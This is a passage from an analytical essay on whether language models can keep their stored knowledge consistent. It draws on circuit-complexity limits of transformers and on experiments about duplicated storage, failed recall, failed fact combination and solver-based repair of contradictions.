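The impossibility of a full consistency check carries over to networks more easily, because it doesn't depend on how much work it takes to search memory. At one operation per row, the 2 × 10¹¹ operations that a network performs with its weights for one token would cover a truth table for 37 propositions, since 2³⁷ is about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A million tokens would cover 57 propositions. Attention over a context that grew to a million tokens would add about nine times as many operations, which would raise the number only to 60. Counting only the operations with the weights, the 138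 propositions in Cherniak's example would take about 1.7 × 10³⁰ tokens.

These figures overstate what the network can check, because checking a row takes more than one operation and a forward pass cannot devote all its multiplications to truth tables. But a model could instead write the beliefs out and pass them to a SAT solver, which is fast on many large problems. Even after the theoretical advances of October 2026, Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the technique behind these solvers.

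Before using a solver, the model would have to turn its stored knowledge into sentences. A million facts at 20 tokens each would make a list of 20 million tokens. A developer could generate that list but would have trouble showing that it was complete, because the model might give different answers to differently worded questions. People have the same difficulty listing their beliefs. A model with an outside store at least has a definite list of documents.

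### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Operation counts don't reflect that some operations have to wait for others. Complexity theorists study this with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are true or false. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same depth can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

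*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the main circuit classes. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output "true" when more than half of their inputs are true. In NC¹ each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

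William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Circuits with majority gates can add, multiply and average such numbers in constant depth, so they can also compute any fixed number of layers in constant depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without written reasoning put them inside TC⁰.

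Suppose a model has to work out where five people in a row of seats are sitting after a long list of swaps. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that problems of this kind are as hard as any in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length.

This limit is less severe in practice because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, which may fit in a 100-layer network. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that it is enough for the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. But the method needs all the swaps to be in the context from the start. A network cannot pair off lookups in this way when each fact is in its weights and it has to finish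 one lookup to know what to look up next.

Written reasoning makes the problem easy, since the model can write down the seating after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers writing a polynomial number of tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. Such proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape while reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the machine's current position, then looks back for the last symbol written there and produces the next step.

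The gain comes from taking steps in sequence, not merely from doing more computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that adding a polynomial number of blank tokens to the input lets a transformer do much more computation, but because it processes the blanks in parallel, it can still solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the padded network also runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions grows as (log n)ᵈ for input length n, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. These are the problems solvable by circuits like those for TC⁰, but with depth that grows at that rate. Written reasoning can solve still more problems, but it is slow because each token has to wait for the one before.

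If a model's beliefs are simple "or" statements, a single pass can confirm that a given row of a truth table makes them all true, but deciding whether such a row exists is NP-complete. So if P and NP differ, no polynomial amount of written reasoning is enough to check every possible set of beliefs for consistency. An unlimited amount would be enough, since it can simulate any Turing machine, but a model with unlimited time would not be in the finitary predicament.

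### Which separations are proved

Many statements about what transformers "cannot" do depend on unproved assumptions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* says plainly that its own hardness result relies on one about circuits of constant and logarithmic depth. In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Claim | Status | Consequence for a fixed-depth transformer |
|---|---|---|
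| AC⁰ ≠ TC⁰ | Proved in the 1980s | Majority gates make a real difference |
| Uniform TC⁰ ≠ PP | Proved in the 1990s | One pass cannot always tell whether most rows make all the beliefs true |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Assumed | One pass cannot follow arbitrarily long lists of seat swaps |
| TC⁰ ≠ P | Assumed | Written reasoning extends what the network can solve |
| P ≠ NP | Assumed | Polynomial written reasoning cannot check every set of beliefs |

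The second row concerns PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of the possible solutions work. "Uniform" means that a simple procedure generates the circuits for every input length, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. Eric Allender's result therefore gives an unconditional limit on a single pass, although it concerns counting the suitable rows of a truth table rather than finding one.

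*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes exponential lower bounds for AC⁰ that date back four decades, and improves on a recent advance by OpenAI for circuits of depth three. It also notes that nobody has proved that any explicit function needs more than a linear number of gates in circuits of logarithmic depth. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called superpolynomial lower bounds for TC⁰ "a central open problem". OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, including a proof that a computer with logarithmic memory can solve no more problems with randomness than without it. The theoretical computer science titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) do not include a separation of TC⁰ from a larger class.

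Circuits with no limit on depth are even harder to analyze. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known lower bound for any function in P is about 3.5n gates, where n is the length of the input. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November did not change this, because it concerns circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits, as Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity.

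*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, *Computational Complexity*, 2026) relates the difficulty of proving that P and NP differ to neural networks. A proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of weights fails on some hard problem, and researchers have no good explanation of why networks are so powerful. Fortnow is confident that the classes differ but sees no good approach to a proof.

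Most experts accept these assumptions, so relying on them is reasonable, but the exponential time hypothesis was also a standard assumption until October. The argument for finite agents is safer when it refers to the methods an agent actually has. No known method lets a language model check everything it has stored.

### Whether training makes stored facts agree

Checking a network's stored facts against each other might be unnecessary if training had already made them consistent. The basic form of training rewards the network for predicting the next token of human text and never compares one stored fact with another, so it could make them consistent only indirectly.

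Sometimes it even rewards inconsistency. Suppose 70 percent of the texts about a dam are engineering reports, which say it was finished in 1911, and 30 percent are tourist brochures, which say 1912. The standard measure of error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Three networks might learn the following:

| What the network predicts | Average error |
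|---|---|
| 1911 with 99% probability, whatever the source | 1.39 |
| 1911 with 70% probability and 1912 with 30%, whatever the source | 0.61 |
| 1911 in reports and 1912 in brochures | 0 |

The network that gives different dates for the dam's completion in different contexts has the lowest error, because it is imitating people who disagree. Search plays no part in this apparent compartmentalization. Such a network might still represent the disagreement accurately, as Cyc does when it confines claims about the Jedi to a Star Wars context. But it contradicts itself if, in its own voice, it tells one user that the dam was finished in 1911 and another that it was finished in 1912.

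However, limited capacity creates some pressure to store one version of a fact and use it everywhere, since this leaves more room for other facts. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested whether training leads networks to do this. They use "compartmentalization" to mean learning the same thing separately for each form in which it appears, which is redundancy rather than contradiction.

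Researchers gave networks up to eight copies of the same vocabulary, so that a text could appear in any of eight codes with no tokens in common. Because the codes had identical structure, a network could have learned everything once and applied it to all of them, but most did not. A network with 42 million weights and eight codes needed five times as many training steps as a network with one code to reach the same error. Larger networks, with up to about a billion weights, also ended training with higher error when there were more codes.

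The networks could share one solution across codes, but training from an ordinary starting point does not reliably produce it. When Howe and Wingate started training with matching tokens represented identically in every code, the penalty disappeared. They could also take a network trained on one code, copy its word representations for the other codes, and restore its previous performance with only 2 percent more training.

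Translations between the codes helped surprisingly little. The networks quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with most numbers of codes they still learned each code separately. For a network with about a billion weights and eight codes, the penalty didn't fall substantially until translations made up half of the training data. Directly rewarding a network for representing the same text similarly in different codes removed about 84 percent of the penalty with eight codes but none of it with two.

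The experiment is deliberately extreme. Real languages share names, numbers and some words, which give a network clues that they describe the same world. The largest network here was also only about a hundredth of the size of the one used for the calculations above. Still, the experiment shows that a network can fail to connect two bodies of knowledge even when it is able to and combining them would help. If it stores a fact separately in two forms, later training on one form may leave the other unchanged, and the two can then contradict each other. This division comes from how training finds a solution, so it could affect a dense network that uses every weight for every token.

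Developers could add training that rewards consistent answers, which would presumably remove some contradictions but could not practically cover them all. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If checking a pair took 100 tokens, checking every pair would take our 100-billion-weight network about 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the 6 × 10²⁴ or so needed to train it on ten trillion tokens, at about six operations per weight per token. Checking pairs would also miss contradictions that arise only among three or more facts.

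Cherniak's agent can repair its memory whenever two conflicting beliefs become active together, but a language model in ordinary use can't correct its weights this way. It may detect that it has given two dates for the dam, work out which is right, and use that date for the rest of the conversation. But unless it saves the correction to external memory or its developers retrain it, the next conversation will start with the same contradiction.

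## What experiments show about divided knowledge in language models

A language model that gets a question about a dam wrong may still have learned the information needed to answer it. Perhaps it learned a fact from Spanish text and never connected it with what it knows in English. It may have stored the fact in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Or it may recall two facts that together give the answer but fail to combine them.

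Duplicate storage, failed recall and failed combination bear on Cherniak's argument in different ways, though researchers often discuss them together. Duplicates waste space even if the model always finds what it needs. Failed recall is the mistake Smith made with the match. Failed combination would be like Jones thinking of both equations at once and still not seeing that a = c, which Cherniak thought would make people doubt that Jones had understood the question.

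### The same text in eight codes

The clearest evidence of duplicate storage comes from Howe and Wingate, who trained networks on text in up to eight codes. Their basic vocabulary contains 16,384 tokens, each with its own number. They add 16,384 to every number to write a text in a second code, and 32,768 to write it in a third. With eight codes, a word that forms a single token has eight different numbers, and the network cannot infer from the numbers alone that they mean the same thing.

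They trained networks of six sizes, from 1.1 million weights to about a billion, on roughly 131 billion tokens of web text each. The total stayed the same however many codes there were, so a network with eight codes saw only about 16 billion tokens in each. They measured the effect on learning by comparing how long networks took to reach the same error:

slowdown = training steps with several codes ÷ training steps with one code

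If the codes shared nothing and the amount of text were the only limit, eight codes should make learning eight times slower. Learning was only five times slower in the network with 42 million weights, so the network may have shared a little between codes, or something besides the amount of text may have limited it.

More training did not make up for the difference. After a million steps, networks with more codes had leveled off at a higher error, which suggests that they had run out of capacity, even though they had more weights. Each code needs its own word representations, so the 42-million-weight network grows to 159 million weights with eight codes.

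Another test supports the capacity explanation. A network with two codes learned English in one of them as efficiently as a network with one code when the other code contained random tokens. When the other code contained English or Russian, the network's progress in English leveled off early. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so they use little of the network's capacity.

Ordinary training misses the solution that the codes could share, so Howe and Wingate tried to help it by rewarding networks for giving the same text similar activations in different codes. In a network with 14.7 million weights, the benefit depended heavily on the number of codes:

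| Codes | Share of the penalty removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 4 | 26% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 8 | 84% |

Translations between codes followed a similar pattern. They helped small networks with eight codes, but in a billion-weight network with two codes, the extra error rose from 0.15 to 0.24 as the share of translations increased. With weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training, translations also helped with six codes, but only when they made up three quarters of the data. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation, but merging duplicates may help more when there are more of them.

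The eight codes are artificial, but the same study found a similar problem with ordinary formats. A network with 35 million weights learned facts about 15,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. Some networks saw only short biographies, while others also saw questions and answers about the same facts. The table shows how many facts they could recall when completing a biography:

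| Training data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, in separate codes | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, in the same code | 18.8% |

The questions added no new facts, and the networks trained on them could answer nearly all of them. But learning the same facts in a second format made the networks much worse at recalling those facts in the first. Separate codes prevented any sharing and still gave better results than the normal arrangement, so the formats must have interfered with each other.

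Cherniak's compartments save search time, but the duplicates in these networks waste capacity and slow down learning, and they don't make a dense network any faster in return. Cherniak's compartments also hold different beliefs that an agent rarely compares, while the networks learned the same patterns repeatedly.

These results may not apply to much larger models. Howe and Wingate ran most of the experiments only once, with passages of 64 tokens. When they trained somewhat larger networks on English and Chinese Wikipedia, the networks shared little between the languages early in training, but the researchers make no claim about still larger ones.

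### Stored facts that a question does not bring up

Larger models also have trouble transferring knowledge between languages. In 2025 Omer Goldman and colleagues tested leading models on facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language. According to Howe and Wingate, models that answered without written reasoning consistently failed to recall these facts in other languages. Howe and Wingate also cite a 2024 study in which Maxim Ifergan and colleagues tested models with about seven billion weights. The number of facts these models recalled in at least one language was more than three times the number they recalled in the average language.

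Either duplicate storage or failed recall could explain why a model wrongly answers an English question about a fact it learned in French, and the wrong answers would look the same in both cases. The model might keep separate stores for French and English, so that a fact it read in French never gets into the English one. Or it might have a single store but fail to recall the fact because the English question is a poor match for it.

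In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate storage from recall. They gave a model an article's text up to the point where a fact appeared, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually succeeded at either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the article, two of which asked about the fact in reverse, and get each one right in more than half of its gradable attempts.

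The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third without written reasoning, and still missed 11 or 12 percent when they used it.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, because the standards are not equally strict. A model has to pass only one of two storage tasks but all four recall questions. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 81 percent of the time. However, popular and rare facts face the same tests, and rare ones are much harder to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages were:

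| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without written reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with written reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Reversing the questions made a significant difference, but rewording them did not. A model trained on text stating that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may correctly answer where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig there. Jack, similarly, could recall his neighbor's apartment from her name but not her name from her apartment. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this problem in language models in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

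*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that the reversal curse arises in a simplified network trained on facts in only one direction. When asked the reverse question, the network scores the correct answer no higher than the wrong ones.

Current models have a milder form of the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Written reasoning reduced the difference from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models connect the two names in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

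The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the list of answers can supply the missing cue. A model that learned only which club each band first played could see "Oasis" among the options, recall where Oasis first played, and pick the right band without any link from the club to the band. Written reasoning may work the same way if the model lists several bands and considers each.

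Some evidence suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately even when they can use both. Researchers can reduce the reversal curse by training a model to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the training makes the model predict each of the two names. Even then, the activations looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in either direction. The training may therefore add a second copy of the fact, which later training could change without changing the first.

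### Known facts that a model does not combine

Questions that need two facts are hard to study because a model may remember the final answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. For example, they taught models that Russ's spouse is Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

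They used 693 such pairs of facts and four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers kept the combined questions about the other 243 pairs for the test. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They generally answered the combined questions well with written reasoning, but did no better than chance without it.

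One possible cause is that the network stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that a random arrangement would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so storage order could not explain a complete failure. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first kind of fact in its early layers and the second kind in later ones. The model still performed at about chance.

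They had more success under other conditions:

- When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the combined questions.
- It could also answer some when both facts were in the prompt, even among facts about ten other sets of people and cities.
- When one fact was invented and the other was something the model already knew, such as who created a programming language, it got about 20 percent right.

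The last result shows that the model can combine facts it learned separately, but not reliably. It knew nearly all the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it could have answered about 64 percent of the questions if it had always combined what it knew.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents Hay differently as an answer and as the subject of a question. In training, "Hay" was the answer to a question about Russ and the subject of a question about birthplaces. The network may produce a representation that is good for writing "Hay" but bad for looking up where Hay was born. Once it writes the name, it reads the name back as input and can look up the birthplace. If so, the model fails to combine the facts partly because it does not find the right cue. But this explanation does not account for why the model does better when one of the facts is already familiar.

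Other studies have looked inside networks to find where they fail. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which a network retrieved the intermediate answer but its later layers often did not use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found something similar when models had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When a model answered wrongly, its activations still contained both numbers but not their sum.

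Language models can fail to combine facts even when they don't need to recall any of them from their weights. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were born in the same years as them, and asks when one of the others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about half the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The difficulty cannot be searching a large memory, because all the facts fit into a few short sentences.

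The most advanced models do much better. Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 informal prompts that required an immediate answer. In one group of questions, the model had to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Some versions also made the city harder to identify:

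| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "Einstein's birthplace" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Astra may have skipped some steps, and 24 prompts are not a systematic sample. However, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports large improvements on tasks with several sequential steps, including repeated lookups. It estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can complete half of the tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

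The cause of this improvement is unclear. Subramani hypothesizes that Astra runs its activations through the same layers more than once. If so, when a fact is stored in a layer too early to be used on one pass, Astra could use it on the next. But Raschka treats the reports about Astra's design as rumors. Whatever the cause, the failures of earlier models did not reflect a fixed limit on language models' ability to combine facts without writing out the steps.

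### Using a solver to remove contradictions

A model that does not combine its beliefs will also miss contradictions among them. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) used a separate program to compare a model's beliefs. They counted a statement as a belief if the model answered yes when asked whether it was true. In one of their examples, the model believes that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, and is more confident about spiders.

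The REFLEX system starts with the possible answers to a question. It prompts the model for statements that would support each answer, and then for statements that would support those. It also adds the negation of each statement and prompts the model to rate its confidence in every statement and every link between statements. The resulting graph of related beliefs has more than 350 nodes on average.

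A program related to a SAT solver then decides which beliefs to change. It looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost:

total cost = confidence in each belief it reverses + confidence in each rule it breaks

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the claim that a dam is cracked, 0.6 to the claim that it is sound, and 0.8 to the rule that a cracked dam is not sound. These can't all be true, and rejecting any one of them carries a penalty equal to its confidence. The solver therefore rejects the claim that the dam is sound, which has the smallest penalty, and keeps the other two.

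On three sets of questions, REFLEX made the beliefs in the graphs 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without reducing the accuracy of the answers. Greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy, because the solver relies on the model's confidence. If the model had assigned confidence above 0.9 to both the rule and the belief that the dam was sound, the solver would have removed the belief about the crack, even if that belief was true.

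This is close to how Cherniak thought a finite agent should deal with contradictions. REFLEX gathers a limited number of relevant beliefs and repairs the conflicts it finds, without checking every belief. But it does not change the model's weights, so the same contradiction can return with the next question, and the graphs for two questions can contradict each other.

### More computation or better cues

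Even meaningless extra tokens should help if models fail because they do too little computation before answering, but if they fail because they store knowledge separately, only tokens that cue the relevant knowledge should help.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, came close to testing these predictions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. They then replaced its written reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until the text was as long as the original reasoning. The table compares how often a single answer was right:

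| What the model wrote before answering | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the figures for ordinary reasoning come from a separate analysis in the same paper, but meaningless text seems to account for most of the improvement in single answers. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole benefit.

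The content of the reasoning text mattered more when Gekhman and colleagues measured the model's chance of being right at least once in up to 100 attempts. By this measure, meaningless text of any length did worse than ordinary reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, meaningless text became more useful as it grew to about 2,000 tokens, then less useful as it grew further.

They also extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. The model did better when it saw only this list than when it saw meaningless text of the same length. On EntityQuestions, a list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

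Two examples from Gekhman and colleagues fit different explanations. The model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but got it right after a long stretch of meaningless text. It also failed to name the tenth king of Nepal. Meaningless text did not help there, but a list of facts about the earlier kings did. The researchers compare the effect of those related facts to spreading activation in human memory.

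Neither explanation is sufficient on its own. A missing cue doesn't explain why meaningless text helped, and too little computation doesn't explain why related facts helped more than meaningless text of the same length.

Even the benefit of meaningless text may come partly from better cues. Each extra token passes through all the layers and can attend to the question again, which gives the model another chance to form a cue that matches the stored fact. Brauer and colleagues found that models use meaningless tokens to process the question again, and that such tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one kind of two-step question from 61 to 70 percent. But *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that these tokens do not help when each step depends on the result of the one before, so they cannot replace written steps on such problems.

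Calderon and colleagues found evidence that written reasoning helps models find what they have stored. In models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that they did not seem to have stored. Written reasoning may help by adding computation or by providing better cues. These results do not show which, because both would help more with facts that are already in the weights.

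Cues can also mislead a model when they are false. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all these facts were correct and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

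They estimated that choosing only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. This method checks each statement against outside sources, so it can catch a false belief that is consistent with the model's other beliefs. It does not look for contradictions among those beliefs, as REFLEX does.

These experiments provide less evidence about separate storage than about recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefits from both extra tokens and related facts, but the tests do not show whether it keeps the facts in separate stores. Howe and Wingate's networks clearly learned the same material separately, but the researchers did not test whether written reasoning could connect it. A more direct test would be to teach a model a fact in only one language or code and then ask about it in another. If translating the question helped and adding the same amount of meaningless text did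 not, that would be good evidence that separate storage was the problem.
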